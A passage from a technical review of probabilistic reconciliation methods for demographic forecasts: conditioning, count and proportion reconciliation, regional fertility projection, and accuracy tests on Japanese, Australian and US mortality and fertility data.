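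Conditioning is harder when the forecasts include rates. Hu and Kang show that the result depends on how the forecaster writes the constraint. Suppose one analyst keeps the futures in which deaths are within 10 of the population times the death rate, and another keeps those in which deaths divided by population are within 0.1 per 1,000 of the death rate. With 100,000 people, the second rule also allows a difference of 10 deaths, but with 200,000 people it allows 20. The second analyst therefore keeps relatively more futures with large populations. This difference remains however small both tolerances are, so a forecaster has to state which rule applies.

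The faster approximation that Biswas and colleagues tested on Swiss cantons is a form of conditioning. It passes a small set of chosen points through the ratios and fits a normal distribution to the result, instead of moving 1,000 simulated futures one at a time. This cut the time for the immigration data from about five seconds to less than a tenth of a second. The method assumes that errors in the detailed forecasts are unrelated to errors in the totals and rates, which the researchers acknowledge may be unrealistic.

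### Small counts

Normal distributions work badly for rare events. If the expected number of deaths in a village next year is 1.5 and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events, the standard error is 1.2. A normal 95% interval would run from −0.9 to 3.9 deaths. Reconciliation based on normal distributions can also produce fractions of a death, and it doesn't directly give the probability that nobody dies.

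Adding the upper ends of the parts' ranges can even understate the upper end of the total when counts are small. An example from Hu and Kang can be applied to two villages, each with an independent 4% chance of one infant death. The 95th percentile is zero deaths in each village, but the chance of at least one death across both is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of the total is one.

Conditioning can handle counts directly because it only changes the probabilities of outcomes that already add up. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu, 2022) illustrates this with the two halves of a year, but the same numbers work for two villages. Each village has an even chance of zero or one death. A separate forecast of their combined deaths gives a 50% chance of none, 20% of one and 30% of two.

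| Deaths in village 1 | Deaths in village 2 | Probability from the villages | Probability of that total | Product | Reconciled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.250 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.3. The chance of no deaths in either village is now 42%, between the 25% implied by the village forecasts and the 50% forecast for the pair. Using the forecast for the pair also lowers each village's chance of a death from 50% to 42%.

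The method treats the forecast for the total as evidence independent of the forecasts for the parts. If they all come from the same death records, the method counts some of that evidence twice, and the reconciled probabilities can understate the uncertainty.

*Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) moves probability from outcomes that don't add up to outcomes that do. It chooses the shifts that would have given past forecasts the best Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. The method reconciles larger hierarchies in stages because the number of outcomes grows very quickly. For example, ten areas with up to five deaths each have about 60 million possible combinations.

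### Tilting a distribution, and proportions

*Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (Comiskey, 2026) first combines the distributions for the parts into a distribution for the total, assuming that the parts are independent. It then uses exponential tilting to reweight that distribution so that its mean matches a separate forecast of the total. If $f(u)$ is the original probability of a total of *u*, the new probability is proportional to $e^{\gamma u}f(u)$. A negative γ favours smaller totals, and any total that had zero probability before tilting still has zero probability afterwards.

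Suppose deaths in two villages have independent Poisson distributions with means of 1.5 and 2.5. Total deaths are then Poisson with a mean of 4. If a separate forecast gives a total of 3, the method sets γ to ln(3/4), and the total becomes Poisson with a mean of 3. The chance of no deaths rises from 1.8% to 5.0%.

But the method doesn't change the villages' forecasts, which still sum to 4, so the means no longer add up, although Comiskey calls the results coherent. A forecaster could restore the sum by tilting the villages' forecasts by the same γ. For Poisson counts, this is the same as scaling both means by three-quarters, to 1.125 and 1.875. Tilting corrects only the mean, so the total's interval can still be too narrow if the villages' errors are positively correlated.

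Comiskey tested the method on weekly syphilis cases in American states, regions and the whole country. The error score compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, and lower is better. Adding the state distributions without tilting gave a national score five times that of a conditioning method. With tilting, the national score was 4% worse than the conditioning method's, and the score for all the series together was about the same.

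Proportions, such as the share of births that end in an infant death, must lie between 0 and 1. Forecasters often convert a proportion *p* to its logit, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, reconcile the logits with MinT and convert back. Converting back introduces a bias, as it does with logarithms. If the logit forecast corresponds to 11.9% and has a standard error of 0.5, the actual proportion will average about 12.9%. If the errors are symmetrical, the bias is zero at 50% and peaks near 21% and 79%, although Comiskey describes it as largest near 50%. The converted forecasts also don't add up exactly, for the same reason as with logarithms.

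Comiskey avoids the conversion by giving each area's contribution a beta distribution, which has lower and upper limits. For example, if a state has 35% of births, its infant deaths cannot exceed 35% of the nation's births. The method's national error score for Australian infant mortality from 1993 was 72% lower than that of MinT on logits, which forecast too few deaths. Results for the states were mixed. The score for all series together was seven times worse, mainly because the method does not adjust the forecasts for each sex within each state.

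### Regional fertility and the national distribution

The United Nations publishes probabilistic projections of national fertility, based on a Bayesian model that simulates many possible futures for each country. *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* (Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland, 2017) extends these projections to regions. Its simplest method multiplies every simulated national rate by the region's current ratio to the nation. If a region has 1.8 children per woman and the country has 1.5, the ratio is 1.2. A simulated national rate of 1.4 then gives a regional rate of 1.68, and a national rate of 1.7 gives 2.04.

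With fixed ratios, all regions move together perfectly and can never change places, although real regions do. The preferred version lets each ratio α vary:

$$
\alpha_t - 1 = 0.925\,(\alpha_{t-1} - 1) + \varepsilon_t.
$$

Each step is five years, and the random change $\varepsilon_t$ has a standard error of at most 0.045. A region 20% above the national rate would, on average, be 9% above it after 50 years. The model uses a smaller random change for countries whose regions are already alike, so the gaps between regions don't grow without limit.

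They compared this with a model that treats a country's regions as the UN treats the world's countries. Each region has its own path, and national data inform the regional estimates but not the other way round. One version includes the correlation between the regions' errors, and another treats the errors as independent.

The test used 1,092 regions in 47 countries. The researchers removed the data for 1995 to 2010, refitted the models and checked how often the 80% intervals contained the actual rates, then did the same for 1990 to 2010. They also checked the intervals for each country's average regional rate, which depend on the correlation.

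| Method | Regions, 1995–2010 | Country averages, 1995–2010 | Regions, 1990–2010 | Country averages, 1990–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National futures × varying ratio | 82.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| National futures × fixed ratio | 76.2% | 78.8% | 65.6% | 72.2% |
| Separate regional paths, correlated errors | 75.1% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| Separate regional paths, independent errors | 75.2% | 38.7% | 64.6% | 26.7% |

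Ignoring the correlation leaves intervals for country averages that contain only 39% of outcomes in the shorter test and 27% in the longer one. Checking the intervals for single regions would not reveal this problem, because they barely change.

Scaling the national futures works better because most of the uncertainty about a region's fertility is shared with the rest of the country. In the longer test, even the best method fell short of 80% coverage. It projected fertility too high by about 0.2 children per woman on average, and widening the intervals would not remove that bias.

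The method links the regions to the national distribution, but it doesn't force their rates to match the national one. In some futures, the random changes push most regions' ratios up together, so the regions' births add up to more than the national path implies. An office could scale the regional births to the national figure separately in each future, which would make every future add up and keep the differences between futures.

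A Bayesian model can also build the adding-up rule into a full set of population accounts. Bryant and Graham did this for New Zealand's regions in *Demographic Estimates and Projections Using Multiple Data Sources*. Their model gives zero probability to any set of figures in which a group's final population differs from its starting population plus arrivals minus departures and deaths. The computer changes one figure at a time, such as deaths in one age group, and updates the later populations to match, because drawing all the figures at random would almost never produce a set that adds up.

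The same model estimates the past and projects the future, so the projections start with the uncertainty in the current population. In an early run on partly synthetic data, the intervals widened and then narrowed between censuses but grew quickly after the last one. The run was too short to give reliable estimates.

### High and low variants

Many official projections come with high and low variants instead of probabilities. A high variant might assume more births, longer lives and more immigration than the main projection. When a statistical office scales local projections to a national variant, as the ONS does for England's migration variants, every area's figures for a given age and sex change by the same factor. The local high variants then sum to the national high variant, just as the upper ends of regional prediction intervals would sum to the national upper end if the regions' errors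 were perfectly correlated.

Treating scaled variants as intervals can therefore mislead users at either the regional or the national level. Suppose the correlation between the ten regions is 0.3 and the office chooses national variants that match the 95% interval, or ±119,000. Scaling gives each region ±11,900. But each region's own 95% interval is ±19,600, so its population would fall outside the scaled range 23% of the time instead of 5%. If the office instead made the variants wide enough for the regions, the national range would be ±196,000, and the total would fall outside it only about once in 800 times.

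The office chooses assumptions that seem plausibly high or low without saying how likely they are, so the variants have no stated probabilities. Combining the high assumptions again adds the ends of intervals, this time for births, deaths and migration. If the three were independent and each had a 95% interval of plus or minus 100,000 people, the combined 95% interval would be plus or minus 173,000, whereas adding the ends gives 300,000. The label "high" also applies only to the total population. More births and immigrants usually lower the percentage of people over 65, which matters to a pension planner, so that percentage can be low in the high variant.

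Regional fertility projections have the same limitation when they follow a single national path. Ševčíková and colleagues describe a US Census Bureau workbook for up to 32 regions in which the user enters one national projection and a long-run fertility level. Every region approaches that level at the same pace as the nation, so each region has one path and no probabilities.

An office without a probabilistic model can estimate uncertainty from the errors in its past projections, as researchers have done for countries and for US counties. The office needs to measure these errors separately for districts, regions and the country, because the errors for larger areas already reflect the correlation between errors in their parts.

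## Does reconciliation make forecasts more accurate?

In most tests on demographic data, reconciliation has reduced the average error of point forecasts. It has also made forecasts of some series less accurate and often made prediction intervals worse. The mathematical guarantee described earlier covers only a weighted sum of errors over a whole set of forecasts, so a planner can't rely on it for a single district. Researchers therefore set aside the last years of a dataset, forecast them from the earlier years and compare the forecasts with what happened.

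### Death rates in Japan

Shang and Hyndman tested bottom-up and optimal combination on the 168 series of Japanese death rates described earlier. Their base model smooths each year's death rates across ages, summarises the resulting curves with a few yearly indices and forecasts each index with an ARIMA model. They fitted the base model to data for 1975–2003 and forecast 2004–2013, then added one year of data at a time and forecast the remaining years again. This produced ten forecasts for one year ahead, nine for two years ahead, and so on down to one for ten years ahead.

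The table gives the average gap between forecast and actual death rates, ignoring direction, in deaths per 100 people. Each figure is the median over the ten horizons.

| Level | Separate forecasts | Bottom-up | Optimal combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.306 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| Japan by sex | 0.318 | 0.218 | 0.276 |
| 8 regions | 0.286 | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| Regions by sex | 0.299 | 0.261 | 0.299 |
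| 47 prefectures | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.273 |
| Prefectures by sex | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.415 |

The bottom-up method halved the national error. It leaves the separate forecasts for prefectures by sex unchanged, so their error stays the same. The combination method also improved the national forecasts, but it made the most detailed ones 5% worse.

One year ahead, combination had the smallest error at five of the six levels. From three years ahead onward, bottom-up was the best or equal best at every level. Ten years ahead, the national error was 0.457 for separate forecasts, 0.282 for combination and 0.209 for bottom-up. But combination made the ten-year forecasts for prefectures by sex 11% worse.

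These averages mostly reflect errors at the oldest ages, because every age counts equally and death rates are much higher in old age. A forecast that is 10% too high at every age is off by 0.005 deaths per 100 people at an age when 0.05 in 100 die each year, and by 2.5 per 100 at an age when 25 in 100 do. A method could therefore do well in the table and still forecast deaths at working ages poorly.

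### Where the bottom-up gain came from

Shang and Haberman repeated the comparison for ages 60 and over, with one more year of data and horizons of up to 15 years. As described earlier, the gain from the bottom-up method nearly vanished at the national level when they used actual exposures instead of forecast ones. The results for the other levels show where the gain came from. The table again gives median errors in deaths per 100 people.

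| Level | Separate forecasts | Bottom-up, forecast exposures | Bottom-up, actual exposures | Combination, forecast exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Japan by sex | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 8 regions | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Regions by sex | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 47 prefectures | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Prefectures by sex | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

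With forecast exposures, the bottom-up method cut the error by 19% to 32% for series that combine women and men, but by no more than 8% for series that separate them. The difference probably comes from the exposure shortcut described earlier, which overstates men's share of the older population and so raises the combined death rate. Since a higher rate reduced the error, the forecast death rates themselves were probably too low. Better exposure forecasts would have removed most of the gain.

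The same study used the forecasts to price annuities that pay a yearly sum for a fixed number of years, as long as the buyer is alive. The price is the sum of the payments, each multiplied by the chance that the buyer survives to receive it and discounted for interest. At 3% interest, an annuity paying $1 a year for 15 years would cost $11.90 if the buyer were certain to survive. For 85-year-old women in one Japanese region, the price was $8.30 with separate forecasts, $8.36 with bottom-up and $8.50 with combination.

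An insurer with 10,000 such customers, each receiving $20,000 a year, would charge about $39 million less in total with the separate forecasts than with combination. At age 60, the prices of a five-year annuity differ by less than 0.1%, because nearly everyone survives the five years. The data end in 2014 and the prices depend on later death rates, so the data cannot show which price was closest to the true cost.

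### Infant mortality in Australia

In Australia, bottom-up made the national forecasts much worse. Shang used infant death rates from 1933 to 2003 for the country and its eight states and territories, each with a female, male and total series, which makes 27 series. The base forecasts came from ARIMA models and ran up to 20 years ahead. The models were fitted first to 1933–1983, then refitted with one more year of data at a time. The table gives the average error over all horizons, in deaths per 1,000 births.

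| Level | Separate forecasts | Bottom-up | Combination, equal weights | Combination, separate variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Australia by sex | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 8 states and territories | 2.54 | 2.97 | 2.13 | 1.87 |
| States and territories by sex | 3.06 | 3.06 | 2.28 | 2.02 |

The most detailed forecasts were too high by 2.7 deaths per 1,000 births on average, which accounts for most of their average error of 3.1. Infant mortality fell faster than forecast almost everywhere, so the errors did not cancel when the bottom-up method combined the states. Twenty years ahead, the bottom-up national forecast was 1.9 deaths per 1,000 births too high, while the direct national forecast was off by 0.6.

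Both versions of combination reduced the errors for states and territories by 16% to 34%. In Shang's comparison of 20-year forecasts, combination with equal weights made the largest difference for the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory, which have small populations and few infant deaths. It changed the forecasts for most of the other states very little.

Actual exposures helped here, unlike in Japan. They reduced the national error from 0.59 to 0.43 for combination with equal weights and from 1.19 to 0.94 for bottom-up, but bottom-up was still less accurate than the separate national forecasts.

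### Fertility by region and birthplace

Reconciliation may matter more when the groups differ greatly. In 2020, the total fertility rate was 1.65 for all women in Australia, 2.07 for those born in New Zealand and 1.12 for those born in China. Yang, Shang and Raymer (2024), in *Forecasting Australian fertility by age, region, and birthplace*, divided the country into 11 regions and 47 smaller areas, and women into 19 groups by birthplace. Combining all of these gives 1,121 series of birth rates by age.

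One study used a smooth-curve model similar to the one for Japan and compared three reconciliation methods: bottom-up, ordinary combination and minimum trace (MinT). MinT gave the most accurate forecasts when the series were grouped by region.

The data make this test easier than a real forecast. Births and populations were available only for five-year age groups and five-year periods. The researchers interpolated them to single ages and single years, producing 31 yearly curves for 1981 to 2011 from at most seven periods. Interpolated years don't vary independently, so a model that extends a smooth line will look more accurate than it would on real annual births. Some of the series are also very sparse. For example, no census recorded any woman in Central West Queensland from the group "Other North-East Asia", so the researchers left that series out.

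### Monthly and annual deaths in the United States

Forecasts can also fail to add up over time. Monthly deaths must sum to the annual total, but forecasts from separate monthly and annual models usually don't. Li, Zhou and Pitt (2026), in *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models*, studied this with US deaths at ages 20 to 90 from 1999 to 2019. They fitted one Lee–Carter model to annual death rates and another to monthly deaths, then reconciled the forecasts by optimal combination. They also built a joint model in which a single monthly index drives both series, and the annual index is the average of its 12 monthly values.

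The table gives the average percentage error in annual death rates for 2015 to 2019. The forecasters had data up to February of the first year they forecast.

| Method | 1st year | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual model | 5.16 | 6.03 | 7.09 | 8.00 | 9.00 |
| Monthly model, added up | 5.43 | 6.42 | 6.94 | 7.29 | 7.59 |
| Annual and monthly models, reconciled | 5.01 | 5.77 | 6.41 | 6.91 | 7.28 |
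| Joint model, monthly forecasts added up | 5.17 | 5.96 | 6.09 | 6.60 | 6.78 |
| Joint model, reconciled | 5.02 | 5.82 | 6.27 | 7.18 | 7.53 |

In every year, the reconciled forecasts from the two separate models were more accurate than either model's own forecasts. By the fifth year, reconciliation had closed about three-quarters of the accuracy gap between the annual model and the joint model. Reconciling the joint model's own forecasts helped slightly in the first two years and made them worse after that. The joint model already shares information between months and years, so reconciliation has little to add.

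Reconciliation loses its advantage late in the year. In October, ten months of deaths are already known, and the monthly model forecasts the current year's death rates with an error of 2.4%. Reconciliation raises this to 3.7%. It uses weights estimated from forecasts made before the year began, so it still gives weight to an annual forecast that ignores the ten months of data. Population forecasters would face the same problem if they combined an old national projection with local projections based on a new census without changing the weights.

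### Prediction intervals

Researchers compare prediction intervals using an interval score, where lower is better. For an 80% interval, the score is the width of the interval plus a penalty of ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If the interval runs from 4 to 6 deaths, an outcome of 5 gives a score of 2, and an outcome of 3.5 gives a score of 2 + 10 × 0.5, or 7.

The table gives average scores for the two Japanese studies and the Australian infant mortality study, in deaths per 100 people (or per 100 births). Combination uses equal weights in the later Japanese study and the Australian one.

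| Data | Level | Separate forecasts | Bottom-up | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, all ages | Nation | 1.09 | 1.27 | 1.61 |
| Japan, all ages | Prefectures by sex | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Japan, 60 and over | Nation | 3.23 | 3.91 | 4.94 |
| Japan, 60 and over | Prefectures by sex | 8.24 | 8.29 | 8.40 |
| Australia, infants | Nation | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Australia, infants | States and territories by sex | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.37 |

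Reconciliation made the national intervals worse in all three studies, although it improved the national point forecasts in both Japanese studies. In Australia, the national interval score more than tripled. At the most detailed level, reconciliation changed the scores by only a few per cent.

Shang suggests that forecasting the exposures adds uncertainty to the reconciled intervals. Using the actual exposures closed only about a third of the gap in the Australian national scores, so there must be other causes. One possibility is that the simulated errors are less correlated across regions than the real ones, which would make the national interval too narrow.

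Shang and Hyndman concluded that bottom-up gave the best intervals overall for Japan, but the published figures don't support this. The scores for separate forecasts of the eight regions are identical to those for the 47 prefectures at every horizon, which is almost certainly a copying error. If we leave out the regions and average the other four levels, the separate forecasts score best (1.52), followed by bottom-up (1.60) and combination (1.75).

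The fertility study is also unclear on this point. Its abstract says MinT with the regional grouping produced the most accurate intervals, but its introduction says the separate and reconciled intervals were about equally accurate.

In the US study of monthly deaths, the reconciled intervals were much narrower than those of the joint model. Li and colleagues warn that this does not make them better. The separate models do not account for error in their estimated indices, and the weights come from one-year-ahead errors, so the intervals may not widen enough at longer horizons.

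### What a better base forecast gains

Improving the base model can matter more than reconciling its results. In Shang and Haberman's study of Japanese people aged 60 and over, the smooth-curve model's forecasts for prefectures by sex had a median error of 1.05 deaths per 100 people before any reconciliation, 37% lower than the Lee–Carter model's 1.67. At that level, bottom-up reconciliation leaves the forecasts unchanged, and combination with equal weights made them worse.

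Shang and Haberman attribute the smooth-curve model's advantage over Lee–Carter to its smoothing, which removes random variation at the oldest ages, and to its use of more than one yearly index where one does not describe the data well. The advantage was much smaller for the whole country, where the median error fell from 0.72 to 0.65. It also depended on how far ahead the forecast was. In the single forecast 15 years ahead, Lee–Carter was more accurate, with a national error of 0.54 compared with 0.90 for the smooth-curve model.

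The US test with census divisions supports the same conclusion, since most of its short-term gain came from replacing the Lee–Carter forecasts. Reconciliation can therefore look more effective than it is in a study with a weak base model, because almost any additional forecast will help.

### Why different methods win

Bottom-up forecasting works well when detailed forecasts are nearly as accurate as national ones. In the first Japanese study, the error of the separate forecasts for prefectures by sex was only 1.3 times the national error, compared with 4.4 times for states and territories by sex in Australia. The Japanese model smooths death rates across 101 age groups, which reduces the noise in small prefectures. Infant mortality can't be smoothed this way because it has only one age group.

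Bias in the national forecast also favours bottom-up, and it often grows with the horizon. In Japan, the error of the direct national forecasts rose from 0.134 one year ahead to 0.457 ten years ahead, while the error for prefectures by sex rose only from 0.378 to 0.437. National death rates are much less noisy than local ones, so when the national error is larger than the local error, it must be mostly bias.

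An invented example shows why combining forecasts can be more accurate than summing the regions at first but less accurate later. Suppose two regions each have a forecast with a typical error of 20 thousand people. The national forecast has the same random error, plus a bias that grows by 4 thousand people a year. The random errors are unrelated and do not grow. Combination with equal weights makes the national figure two-thirds of the direct forecast plus one-third of the sum of the regions. The table gives typical errors in thousands of people.

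| Years ahead | National bias | Nation, direct | Nation, bottom-up | Nation, combination | Each region, bottom-up | Each region, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20.4 | 28.3 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 44.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 20.0 | 21.1 |
| 15 | 60 | 63.2 | 28.3 | 43.2 | 20.0 | 25.8 |

Combining the forecasts is more accurate for about eight years, because it averages out random errors. After that, the bias it takes from the national forecast outweighs the gain. Estimating the weights from one-year-ahead errors would not help, because the three forecasts look almost equally reliable at that horizon.

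If the bias is in the regions instead, as it was in Australia, bottom-up passes all of it to the national total, while combining the regional forecasts with a good national forecast can correct part of it. Whether bottom-up or combination is more accurate therefore depends on which level has the larger bias, which the forecaster may not know in advance. Past forecasts can help if the forecaster checks the sign of the average error as well as its size.

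Accuracy also depends on the choice of weights. In Australia, equal weights gave more accurate forecasts for the nation, and separate variances did so for the states. MinT did best in the fertility study, and in the US test with census divisions, an estimated error matrix also gave more accurate forecasts of death rates than equal weights.

Neither Japanese study establishes how bottom-up compares with MinT. Shang and Haberman used equal weights. Shang and Hyndman describe weights based on error variances, but the formula they print for the reconciled forecasts gives every series the same weight. Bottom-up beat a simple form of combination, but a better estimate of the errors might have changed the ranking.

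### Limits of the evidence

These tests use shorter horizons than official projections do. The longest is 20 years, while the ONS projects English local authorities for 25 years and the UK for 100. The long-range results also depend on very few outcomes. The ten-year result for Japan comes from the single year 2013 and the 20-year result for Australia from 2003, so a method that happens to suit that year will look better than it is.

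Four of the five studies in this section forecast death or birth rates, and the fifth forecasts deaths and converts them to rates. None forecasts total population or includes migration, which is usually the hardest part of a local projection. Errors in death rates at age 95 have little effect on the number of school places a district needs. These tests also do not measure how errors in a population projection compound from year to year.

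The evidence comes from five studies of Japan, Australia and the United States, and Han Lin Shang co-wrote four of them. The two Japanese studies use nearly the same data, so they count as little more than one test. All the data end before 2020, so they leave out the Covid-19 pandemic, which raised death rates in many regions at once. Adding up regional forecasts does not cancel errors that the regions share.

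The published tables also average the errors over all series at each level. A local planner would want to know how many prefectures or states had less accurate forecasts after reconciliation, and the tables don't show this.

Shang and Hyndman left out top-down scaling, the largest omission for statistical offices. They excluded top-down methods because these need a single hierarchy, whereas a population can be divided by sex and region in either order. But offices can scale regional projections for women and men separately to the national total for each sex, as the ONS does.

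Part of the missing comparison can be worked out from the published figures. Scaling doesn't change the national forecast, so the national error is the same as that of the separate forecasts. In the first Japanese study, it would have been 0.306 with scaling, compared with 0.151 for bottom-up. In Australia, it would have been 0.69, compared with 1.19. The local errors can't be worked out this way, and scaling could have made them larger or smaller.

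Other research only partly shows whether reconciliation makes local forecasts more accurate. The tests on census tracts adjusted forecasts by age to match a local total, not a national one, and England's record does not separate the effect of scaling from other causes. A statistical office could measure that effect by saving its local projections before and after scaling and comparing both with the next census.
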